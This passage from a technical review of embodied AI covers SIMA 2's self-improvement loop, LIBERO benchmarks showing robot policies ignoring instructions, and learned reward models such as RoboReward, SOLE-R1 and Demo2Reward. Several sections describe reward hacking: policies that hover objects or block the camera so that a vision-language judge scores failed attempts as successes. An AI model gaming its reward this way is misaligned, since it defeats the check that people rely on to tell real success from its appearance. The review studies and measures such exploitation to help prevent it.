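The success rates therefore mostly measure performance on short, direct commands, but the tests cover a wide range of actions. For SIMA 1, the researchers started from a list of common English verbs and added verbs that came up during play. An agent that ignored the verb, as SHIFTT's agents could, would fail many of these tasks.

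The demonstrations in other languages are impressive because all of the agent's recorded play was annotated in English. They suggest that SIMA 2 can connect Gemini's knowledge of language to actions it learned from English instructions. But a few successful examples cannot show how often it fails. The SIMA Team also did not test many people's wordings of the same request, which Hill and colleagues did for SHIFTT. The team says that SIMA 2 can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but does not report how often it asks or whether it uses the answer well.

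In some of the most complex demonstrations, a second model, Gemini Pro, processed the recent video at intervals, kept written notes and sent short instructions to SIMA 2. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram. They also followed the instruction "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", which requires remembering an earlier message.

### Gemini as task setter and reward model

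SIMA 2's training up to this point relied on people to play the games and on programmers to write the checks. In its final experiments, the SIMA Team tried to do without either in new worlds, using Gemini for both jobs:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the game and proposes something the agent can probably do from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
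4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The task setter also receives the agent's results, so it can propose more practice on weak skills. SIMA 2's reward model is a general model with written scoring instructions, so it can score any request in any world that appears on a screen. Unlike the reward models in AGILE and the Playhouse, it did not learn from examples of the tasks it scores.

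The SIMA Team adjusted these instructions until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of videos in a small set. This can rank the videos correctly but still leave the pass mark too high or too low. Suppose the reward model scores two videos 80 and 60, and people agree that the first is better. They may also think that the agent failed in both, but comparing the two videos would not reveal this.

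The SIMA Team collected human ratings of success to calibrate reward models, but its paper and appendix omit an important figure, the rate at which the reward model and people agree on success. Gemini may judge unfamiliar tasks far better than the older model that Du and colleagues tested, but researchers have measured large errors in recent reward models for robots.

Even a fairly accurate reward model can produce a lot of misleading data while the agent still fails most of its attempts. Suppose the agent completes 20 of 100 attempts, and the reward model accepts 18 of these and 8 of the 80 failures as successes. Then 8 of the 26 accepted attempts, or 31 per cent, are false positives, and training on them may teach the agent to repeat its mistakes.

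### Self-improvement in ASKA

The SIMA Team first ran the loop in ASKA without the task setter, using a fixed list of tasks such as "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At the start, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

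These results show that the agent got much better at earning the learned reward, but they are weaker evidence that it got better at the tasks, because the same reward model was used for both training and evaluation. The agent had also practised the tasks on which it was evaluated. If it had learned to earn high rewards without doing the tasks, as Xu and Denil's robot arm did, its scores would have risen in the same way. The comparison with people is also a problem because the score penalises unnecessary actions, so a player who looks around before picking the berries may score lower than an agent that goes straight to them.

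The SIMA Team gives some visible evidence of real learning by showing the agent recognising a rain collector and putting out a campfire, which it could not do before. The team also had a stronger test, the programmed checks for ASKA that it used to compare SIMA 1 with SIMA 2, but it does not report how the self-improved agent did on them.

The second experiment added the task setter, which was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance. These included crafting, which SIMA 2 had found difficult because ASKA's crafting menu works differently from those in its training games. Afterwards, people gave the agent step-by-step instructions for progressing through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which a player unlocks new tools and buildings. The self-improved agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

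This is better evidence because the game's own rules determine progress. An agent can't build a shelter without the materials, however convincing its video looks. The agent had learned to play ASKA without human recordings of the game, so the learned reward must have been accurate enough to teach it something useful. But the SIMA Team reports no success rate over repeated runs. People also chose each instruction, and a helpful instructor can make an agent look more capable by avoiding requests it handles badly. A fairer comparison would give each agent the same instructions and repeat each instruction several times.

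### Self-improvement in generated worlds

The last experiments took place in Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a text description. It produces 24 frames per second in response to the player's controls (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). The worlds can look like real streets or forests, and they stay consistent for a few minutes.

A learned reward is especially useful in a Genie 3 world, because the world has no list of objects for a program to check and usually doesn't display readable messages like those in a commercial game.

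The SIMA Team trained the agent in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all of the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The test worlds and tasks were new, so the agent had not just memorised the city scenes. But the same reward model scored the training and test tasks, so an agent that had learned to exploit the model's errors in a city could do the same in a forest. These tests had no measure like the technology tree that could settle whether this happened.

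The tasks were also simple, and most involved walking to something. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that an agent can perform only a limited range of actions in Genie 3. The experiment therefore left out crafting and most other handling of objects, although its scenery was more realistic than ASKA's.

### Limits and later work

The SIMA Team says that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks that require it to reason through many steps and check whether it has reached the goal. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow its reactions. Precise control and a reliable understanding of complex 3D scenes also remain difficult. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says that the company gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers, which limits how many people can check the results.

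SIMA 2 was still the current version in August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described a research partnership between Google DeepMind and the studio behind EVE Online. Thousands of people share the game's universe, and plans can take months. Google DeepMind wants to use the game to study memory, long-term planning and continual learning, starting with an offline copy without live players.

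Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the next world model, *Genie 4*, in October 2026. It offers more realistic physics and sound, but Google DeepMind's product page lists training agents like SIMA only as a future application. Continuous interaction lasts about a minute, compared with a few minutes in Genie 3, and objects can still change or drift. These changes could mislead a reward model. If the red mushroom disappears while the agent is walking towards it, the video shows a failure even though the agent followed the instruction.

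## LIBERO variants: robots that succeed without reading the instruction

The SIMA Team did not report how often SIMA 2 succeeds without an instruction. Researchers have run this test on policies for robot arms, and one policy did almost as well on some tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. Most of the evidence comes from altered versions of LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated arm handles objects such as bowls, bottles and drawers.

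### How the scene gives the task away

LIBERO has 40 test tasks. Each has a fixed English instruction, such as "push the plate to the front of the stove", and code that checks the result. The tasks form four suites:

- Spatial uses the same objects in different arrangements.
- Object uses different objects in the same arrangement.
- Goal uses the same objects in the same arrangement, with ten different goals.
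- Long has tasks with several stages and varies the objects, arrangements and goals.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are identical, and only the objects' starting positions shift slightly. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the policy can work out the task from the image alone. It can then score above 90 per cent by recognising the scene and repeating the movement it learned there.

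A policy can't infer the task from the scene in the Goal suite, because all ten tasks share one scene. Choosing among ten equally likely goals takes log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, which only the instruction supplies. A policy that ignored the instruction would succeed about 10 per cent of the time.

Most of the policies in this literature learned by imitation. Of the 21 models for which Zhou and colleagues list LIBERO scores, 18 used imitation alone and three used some reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning does not remove the flaw. If the reward is 1 for completing the task, a policy that recognises the scene gets the same reward as one that reads the instruction, so training does not favour reading. Both policies also score the same when tested in the same scenes.

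### LIBERO-Plus: changing one factor at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* tested ten policies while changing seven factors, one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, learned by imitation. RIPT-VLA started from OpenVLA-OFT and trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Changed factor | Average of ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
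|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position and angle | 62 | 37 | 39 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| Object layout | 30 | 20 | 21 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11 | 10 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 16 | 17 |
| Background textures | 23 | 5 | 7 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so the additional reinforcement learning did not cure the weaknesses of the imitation policy.

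Rewording the instructions reduced success less than almost any other change, even when the new wording was strange, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. This could mean that the policies understand language well, or that they hardly use it. To find out which, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success in the Object suite barely changed. But when they replaced the images from every camera with black ones, success fell to almost zero.

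*LIBERO-Plus* reports that blank instructions significantly reduce performance only in the Long suite. This is puzzling because, in the Goal suite, only the instruction specifies which of the ten tasks to do.

The researchers then named a different object in the same scene and changed the goal to match. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings, the arm carried out the original task rather than trying and failing to handle the new object. When told to pick up the butter, for example, it picked up the alphabet soup.

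Further training on more than 20,000 recordings with altered scenes and wordings raised the score of a version of OpenVLA-OFT on *LIBERO-Plus* from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. But the benchmark's reworded instructions all keep the original goal, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had learned to read them.

### LIBERO-PRO: changing what the instruction asks for

Zhou and colleagues included changes to the instruction's meaning in their benchmark. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. When they reworded the instruction, for example by writing "grab" instead of "pick up", average success stayed between 82 and 98 per cent in every suite. Average success was 0 or 1 per cent when they asked for a different task in a familiar scene, using objects and actions that had appeared in training.

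Moving the objects reduced success almost as much. OpenVLA and π0 averaged success rates of about 0 per cent, and π0.5 averaged between 8 and 38 per cent depending on the suite.

In one demonstration, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made the same movement. When they kept the original instruction but replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.

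Results on the Goal suite suggest a narrower conclusion than Zhou and colleagues' claim that the policies disregard the content of the instruction. π0.5 succeeded on 97 per cent of reworded instructions, whereas a policy that ignored them would succeed on about 10 per cent. π0.5 must have used the words to choose among the ten tasks it knew, yet it completed almost none of the new tasks in the same scene. It seems to have treated each instruction as a label for a memorised movement. This explanation also fits another of Zhou and colleagues' demonstrations, in which a policy could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

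### Why a paraphrase test needs a change of meaning

Suppose a robot has learned to put the alphabet soup in the basket, and a bottle of tomato sauce is on the same table. An experimenter can change the instruction's wording, its meaning or both, and the robot can repeat its old behaviour or do something else.

| New instruction | The robot moves the soup, as before | The robot moves the sauce |
|---|---|---|
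| Same meaning: "Grab the soup and set it in the basket" | Correct | Wrong |
| Different meaning: "Put the tomato sauce in the basket" | Wrong | Correct |

A paraphrase test uses only the top row. A robot that ignores language always moves the soup, so it passes this test. Robustness to rewording is therefore evidence of understanding only if the robot also changes its behaviour when the meaning changes. Zhou and colleagues' policies scored 82 to 98 per cent in the top row and 0 to 1 per cent in the bottom row.

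A combined score for the two rows could count a scene only when the robot gets both the paraphrase and the swap right. Over 100 scenes, a robot that ignores language gets every paraphrase right and every swap wrong, so it scores 0. A robot that gets 80 of each right scores at least 60, because its 20 mistakes in each row can affect at most 40 scenes. On the paraphrase test alone, the robot that ignores language would score higher, 100 to 80.

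The swapped instruction should name a task the robot can already perform, because otherwise a failure may reflect its motor skills. SHIFTT's synonym tests included a similar control, since any object in the room could be the target. Here the swap tests the policy, though swapped instructions can also be used to train reward models.

### Blank, vague and shuffled commands

Without this control, a model that ignores the instruction can easily look robust. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO with damaged instructions, before and after applying a method meant to make them follow language more reliably. The table gives success rates in per cent.

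| Instruction | π0 | π0 with the method | π0.5 | π0.5 with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Same words, shuffled | 89 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| "Do something" | 26 | 65 | 47 | 71 |
| Blank | 25 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

Even without the method, π0.5 completed half of the tasks with no instruction. Shuffling the words of the instruction had almost no effect on its performance, which suggests that LIBERO tasks rarely depend on word order. A better test would include both "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the plate on the bowl".

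The method trains the policy on paraphrases written by a language model. It also uses the same kind of guidance as SIMA 1, which amplifies the instruction's effect on each action's score.

Zhan and colleagues count the higher scores in the last two rows as robustness, but the two-by-two example suggests the opposite. "Do something" does not specify a task, so a robot that completes LIBERO's hidden goal after 71 per cent of such commands is relying on the scene. A careful robot would do nothing or ask what the user wants. Zhan and colleagues warn that their policy may hesitate when a command is this vague, which is hard to reconcile with the 71 per cent.

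The guidance doesn't explain the gain on blank instructions either, because a blank instruction makes no difference to the scores, so there is nothing to amplify. The gain presumably comes from differences in training.

Their tests on the Goal suite are more informative, because the scene doesn't reveal the task. π0.5 succeeded 95 per cent of the time with light rewording, but 30 per cent of the time when descriptions replaced the names of objects, such as "the sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks" for a wine bottle. The method did not improve the 30 per cent rate. The difficulty of the wording may also help explain why Kim and colleagues found much larger losses from paraphrasing in *LIBERO-Para* than Zhou and colleagues did.

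### Instructions in other languages

Translation also tests whether a policy uses the words. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions from English into nine languages with Google Translate. OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 97 per cent to between 51 and 65 per cent, depending on the language, and π0.5's fell from 97 per cent to between 55 and 61 per cent.

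Success rates differed widely between suites, which the averages do not show. With Spanish instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 97.8 per cent of episodes in the Object suite and 11.2 per cent in the Goal suite. If it understood Spanish, it should have done well in both. Across all nine languages and both policies, success in the Goal suite was between 6 and 17 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from a policy that cannot tell the ten goals apart.

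Unfamiliar text can also disrupt a policy that doesn't need the instruction. For instance, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in the Object suite fell to 76 per cent when the instructions were in Chinese.

Dong and colleagues examined 100 failures and found that 53 began when the arm moved to the wrong place or object. They also measured how strongly the words influenced the action at each step, relative to the image, and found that this influence was much greater at some steps than at others. Further training on Chinese instructions raised OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Goal suite from 9.8 to 76.4 per cent. Training only on the half of the steps where language mattered most gave 72.0 per cent, while training on a random half gave 0 per cent.

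They also tried a correction that needs no retraining. At the steps where language matters, it shifts the network's internal state towards states recorded at similar moments with English instructions. This raised π0.5's average success in every language to about 80 per cent. But the recordings came from LIBERO's own training tasks, so the result shows that the policy can perform a known task when the instruction is in another language, but doesn't show that it can follow a new request.

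### APT: learning to move before learning to listen

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the neglect of language to the structure of robot data in *APT*. A recording with 300 frames has 300 images and actions but only one instruction. Many vision-language-action models attach a new, untrained action network to a pretrained vision-language model. Because the images vary far more than the sentences, the new network learns to predict actions from the images alone. Training on this shortcut also changes the vision-language model and damages its grasp of language.

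Xu and colleagues split the policy into two factors:

p(action | image, instruction) ∝ p(action | image) × p(instruction | image, action).

The first factor is how likely a movement is in the scene, and the second is how well the instruction fits that movement. Suppose the image alone makes reaching for the soup 70 per cent likely and reaching for the sauce 30 per cent likely. The instruction names the sauce, so it fits the soup movement with probability 0.1 and the sauce movement with probability 0.9. The products are 0.07 and 0.27, so the policy should reach for the sauce with probability 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79.

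APT applies this idea by training in two stages. The action network first learns from images and actions without instructions, while the vision-language model stays frozen. Xu and colleagues then add the instructions and train the whole policy. By then the action network can already produce sensible movements, and the instructions help it choose among them.

On *LIBERO-PRO*'s tests with moved objects and new tasks, APT averaged 27 per cent, compared with 11 for π0.5 and 0 for π0 and OpenVLA. On the new tasks alone, it scored between 12 and 62 per cent, depending on the suite, while π0.5 scored 0 or 1.

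A separate pick-and-place test shows more directly what the first stage contributes. The test uses random layouts and instructions, so the scene does not reveal the target. The same design succeeded with 84 per cent of unfamiliar objects when it included the first stage and 56 per cent when it did not.

APT also did better on a real robot. After 30 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 90 of 110 pick-and-place trials, compared with 63 for π0.5. Most of the difference came from trials with objects, containers or surroundings that had not appeared in training.

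Xu and colleagues also tested LangForce, a method that strengthens the link between instructions and actions. Its success rate averaged 21 per cent on the new tasks in *LIBERO-PRO* but only 7 per cent with moved objects, compared with 21 per cent for π0.5. The researchers suggest that LangForce relied so heavily on language that it made too little use of visual input.

### A reasoning model that learns by reinforcement

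APT still learns from demonstrations, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues used none in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026). They started from Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available vision-language model that reasons in writing before it answers. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons about the task and specifies the gripper's next position and orientation. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

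The training signal is a programmed reward of 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each task eight times from the same starting state. Everything it wrote during attempt i, both reasoning and actions, then gets the same weight in training:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful attempts get a weight of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successes. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the training program discards them because there is nothing to compare.

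This makes it hard to start from a weak model. If a model succeeded 2 per cent of the time on every task, only about 15 per cent of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.98⁸) would contain a success. In the Long suite, where the original model succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time, only 3 per cent would. Tang and colleagues therefore trained on the other three suites first, which raised success in the Long suite to 39 per cent, enough to begin training on it.

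Training on all four suites raised the model's success rate on LIBERO from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 80.6 per cent through the same interface at its highest reasoning setting. The next table compares the percentage success rates of Tang and colleagues' model and π0.5 on LIBERO and *LIBERO-PRO*. The *LIBERO-PRO* scores for π0.5 are Zhou and colleagues' results, averaged over the four suites.

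| Test | π0.5, imitation | Reasoning model, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Objects with a new appearance | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |

π0.5 scores much higher than the reasoning model on the paraphrase test. But when the instruction asks for a different task, π0.5 usually repeats the one it learned in that scene, while the reasoning model completes more than half of the new tasks. The reasoning model is less skilled but follows instructions more closely.

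The model is still sensitive to other changes. On *LIBERO-Plus* it lost 12.2 points on average, about as many as π0.5 (11.2), and it lost 36.5 points when the arm started in a different pose.

Reinforcement learning alone does not explain why this model follows new instructions. RIPT-VLA also trained on LIBERO with a reward of 1 or 0, and it kept the weaknesses of the imitation policy it started from. Tang and colleagues started from a general model that could already read an instruction and inspect a scene, and they suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to act on what it read. Their model also reasons before each move, and its success on LIBERO fell from 74.4 to 21.9 per cent when the reasoning was set to low effort. It differs from π0.5 in its base model, its reasoning and its training method. Training Qwen3.8-27B on demonstrations and testing it on the same swapped tasks would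 help to separate the effects of these differences.

Before the real-robot test, Tang and colleagues trained the model further in another simulator on two tasks: picking up a named object, and using a set square to push three blocks into a row. They then tested it on the same tasks with a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with none for the original model and 7 for a version trained only on LIBERO, which had not been trained on either task. With so few trials, the final model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent.

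The model also copied a painting as a line drawing and chose the right chemical to test whether a solution was alkaline. These demonstrations worked only after the researchers had described the robot and the task in detail. The model is slow, since successful trials took 7 to 24 rounds and each round takes about 4.3 seconds of computation, even on a fast processor.

The real-robot trials used fixed wordings, such as "Pick up the object by 10 cm" with the object's name filled in. On the real robot, Tang and colleagues did not repeat *LIBERO-PRO*'s test of requesting different tasks in the same scene.

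## Reward models on real robots: RoboReward and its successors

Tang and colleagues trained their model in simulators, where code checked whether each attempt had succeeded. With a real arm, a person usually has to watch every attempt and press a key, and a single task can take a hundred attempts or more. *RoboReward*, published in January 2026, examines whether vision-language models can judge the attempts instead. It introduces RoboRewardBench, a test for reward models, and two reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and returns a score.

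### Five scores instead of success or failure

The score depends on how the attempt ends.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several smaller ones are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | All requirements are met |

The researchers chose this five-step scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained a vision-language model to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five steps, and used each prediction as the reward for a robot arm. The arm learned nearly as well with either progress score as with the simulator's true reward, but clearly worse with the learned success-or-failure reward. This is probably because misjudging a near miss changes the reward by one step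 on a five-step scale, but by its full range when the only options are success and failure. The researchers preferred five steps to a continuous scale because people can apply them more consistently.

They also tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They took versions of the model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on new recordings, and used each version to train policies. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83. This supports testing reward models on recordings, which is much cheaper than training robots with them. However, the experiment compared versions of only one model on three tasks, so it doesn't show that a ranking of different models would hold for other robots.

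### Making failures from successful videos

AGILE's training program had plenty of failed states but no labels to separate them from successes. Robot researchers instead have too few examples of failure, because most public robot videos are demonstrations and nearly all of them show success. A reward model trained only on these videos could learn to give every video a 5.

The researchers created failures from these videos in two ways:

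- Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. Suppose a robot has put a pepper in a pot on the stove. For the instruction "place pepper in the shelf", the same video shows partial progress, because the robot did move the pepper. For "clean the pot on the stove", it shows none.
- Clipping keeps the instruction and ends the video early, for example while the gripper is still carrying the pepper.

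Żołna and colleagues and the Playhouse researchers had also swapped instructions, but they took the new instructions from other episodes, which usually gives an obvious failure. Here, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes the video and plans four new commands that the robot's behaviour satisfies to different degrees. Another model writes the commands, and GPT-5 mini checks that the scores fit. Some results are near misses, which a reward model can detect only from details of the outcome.

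The researchers added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for real robots and scored the attempts. This gave them real failures as well as artificial ones. The full training set has 45,072 scored videos, and none of its task descriptions appear in the test set.

Training on artificial failures made the smaller model much more accurate. Its average error on the whole benchmark was 0.845 points with them, 1.075 without the clipped videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. On the RoboArena part of the test, the error stayed at about 0.8 in all three cases. Without artificial failures, every training video from outside RoboArena had a score of 5, so the model may have learned that videos from those laboratories show success.

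### Errors on the benchmark

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. For each example, a person watched the video, read the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's argument for it, and accepted or rejected the score. The researchers discarded the rejected examples.

They measured the mean absolute error,

MAE = (|r̂₁ − r₁| + … + |r̂_N − r_N|) / N,

where r̂ᵢ is the model's score for video i, rᵢ is the correct score and N is the number of videos. If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows six of the 22 models in the ranking. The overall figure is an average over 23 sources of video, each with equal weight, and the last two columns give each model's best and worst source.

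| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Best source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420 | 1.423 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300 | 2.070 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with further training, so comparing their rows shows the effect of that training. The training reduced the overall error by a quarter but the error on RoboArena by only about a tenth. RoboArena is the more realistic test because its failures are real and people scored them.

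GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability. The researchers had used it to remove artificial failures whose scores it disagreed with, so the test contains fewer examples that it would get wrong. On RoboArena, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

Error varies much more between video sources than between models. Five of the six models did worst on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google designed for robots in general, ranked well below RoboReward 8B overall, but on videos of an arm setting a table or making coffee, its error was 0.300 and RoboReward 8B's was 1.200. Most sources have at most 100 test videos, so the figures for individual sources are rough. But a laboratory that picked a reward model by its overall rank could easily pick a poor one for its own robot.

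The average error also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose one model is off by one point on two thirds of the videos. Another is exactly right on five sixths of them and gives a 5 instead of a 1 on the rest. Both have an average error of about 0.67, but the second would be far more dangerous as a reward model because it gives full marks to complete failures.

The ranking dates from January 2026, and some later studies use newer models, such as GPT-5.5.

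### Two tasks on a real arm

The researchers then used the reward models to train a WidowX, a small robot arm, on two new tasks. One instruction told the arm to put a brown toy monkey on a yellow towel, and the other was "Pull the drawer out". The arm started with a policy trained on recordings of other tasks and practised for 6,000 steps, enough for about 86 full-length attempts. It received a reward only at the end of each attempt. In the comparison condition, a person gave the reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

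The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

Twenty trials can establish only large differences. A measured rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent, and a measured 75 per cent with anywhere from 53 to 89. One way to compare two conditions is to ask how often a gap at least as large would appear by chance if both policies were equally good:

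- On the monkey task, the gap between RoboReward and Gemini Robotics-ER (50 against 10) would appear about 1 time in 70.
- On the drawer task, the gap between the same two models (80 against 45) would appear about 1 time in 20.
- The gap between the person and RoboReward on the monkey task (75 against 50) would appear about 1 time in 5.
- Their gap on the drawer task (90 against 80) would appear about 2 times in 3.

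The trials are therefore good evidence that RoboReward was the better of the two reward models for this arm, and that practising with it helped. There were too few trials to show how far it falls short of a person. The researchers would have needed nearly 60 per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 50 and 75 per cent. They also report no repeated training runs, and a second run with the same reward might have produced a better or worse policy.

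### How false positives become reward hacking

Some of Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes would be obvious to a person. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped off to the side and the drawer stayed closed, and a 2 to one in which the arm opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked the model to describe the failed drawer attempt, it correctly listed the objects on the table, but then wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. It seems to have filled in what usually happens next.

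As in the example of SIMA 2's practice, such mistakes matter most while the robot still fails most of the time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and that a reward model accepts 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures. It then rewards 45 successes and 95 failures, so the robot has earned only 45 of its 140 rewards, or 32 per cent. In general, if a share s of attempts succeed, the share of rewards that are earned is

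s × TPR / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successes that the model accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it accepts. With the same model and a success rate of 50 per cent, 90 per cent of the rewards would be earned.

Even at 32 per cent, the robot could still learn if the mistakes were random, because a success would earn a reward nine times as often as a failure. Reward hacking becomes likely when the mistakes are concentrated on a particular behaviour that is easier than the task. Suppose that an arm trying to put the monkey on the towel succeeds 20 per cent of the time. With the acceptance rates above, its average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Suppose also that the arm can hold the monkey above the towel every time it tries. If the reward model accepts half of those attempts, their average reward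 is 0.5, and reinforcement learning will teach the arm to hold the monkey above the towel instead of putting it down.

A reward model's false positive rate therefore depends on the policy it is scoring, and it rises as the arm learns to hover. AGILE's reward model also produced many false positives early on, but it kept training on the agent's latest behaviour and became stricter. The reward models in RoboReward's trials stayed fixed while the policy changed.

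### SOLE-R1: predicted success against true success

Experimenters need a separate measure of success to see whether a robot is exploiting its reward. Google DeepMind did not report one for SIMA 2's scored practice in ASKA. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared reward with separately recorded true success on 40 tasks, six on a real robot and the rest in four simulators. Each policy started with random actions and learned only from the progress that a vision-language model estimated from video.

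When GPT-5 and Gemini models supplied the reward, predicted progress often became high while true success stayed near zero. The policies had found positions of the arm, the objects or the wrist camera that looked like success. For example, when the gripper blocked the view of an object, a model might count the object as lifted.

SOLE-R1, the researchers' own reward model, also started from Qwen3-VL 8B. It repeatedly receives the instruction, the first image, the most recent images and its own previous estimate. It writes down what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a number from −100 to 100 for progress. Its training had two main features:

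- It included many failures. In simulation, a program inserted random actions into demonstrations, so that the gripper wandered off and sometimes recovered, and used the exact distances between gripper, object and goal to calculate progress. For real videos, the researchers played short stretches backwards, as ReWiND's researchers had done.
- After learning to write the explanations, the model trained by reinforcement learning on the progress number itself, with a reward that shrank as its error grew. The number is only a small part of each written answer, so imitation alone gives it little weight.

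Policies trained with SOLE-R1 as the reward reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. SOLE-R1's predicted progress usually stayed low when the policy was failing, so the robot had too little guidance but did not learn to exploit false rewards. The researchers sorted mistakes by hand and classed 9 per cent of SOLE-R1's as imagined successes, compared with 42 per cent of GPT-5's. Missing a brief event, such as a first contact or a latch opening, accounted for 34 per cent of SOLE-R1's mistakes and 14 per cent of GPT-5's.

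Removing the written reasoning from training made progress estimates flatter, and policies got stuck more often. Removing the random-action failures substantially increased reward hacking, even though the reversed videos remained. This suggests that reversed demonstrations don't prepare a reward model for the strange things a learning robot does, since they show only positions from successful attempts.

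In these tests, RoboReward led to almost no success outside Meta-World, one of the four simulators, although it had a lower error than GPT-5 on its own benchmark. This may be because RoboReward gives only one score per attempt, which is little help to an arm that starts with random actions, and because it learned from videos of real robots, while most of these tasks were simulated. Still, the result shows that a low error on recordings does not guarantee a useful reward in a different setting.

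Schroeder and colleagues also used SOLE-R1 to steer an existing policy towards a particular goal when the instruction was ambiguous and the scene cluttered. Median success rose from 2 to 12 per cent, so the reward helped somewhat but was far from solving the task.

### Demo2Reward: rewriting the instruction for the judge

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows reward hacking on a single task. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B at every step whether a simulated arm had put a nut on a peg. The model's reward rose steadily over five training runs, but the arm never completed the task.

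Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the instruction that it receives. It works in four steps:

1. A person provides a few demonstrations, three per task in the simulated experiments, and marks when each one succeeds.
2. A program cuts each demonstration at every possible point, which gives many short videos with known labels.
3. The reward model judges these videos using the current instruction. A second model looks at the mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
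4. If the new instruction scores better, it replaces the old one. The process runs for 100 rounds and starts afresh ten times, and the best instruction becomes the one used in training.

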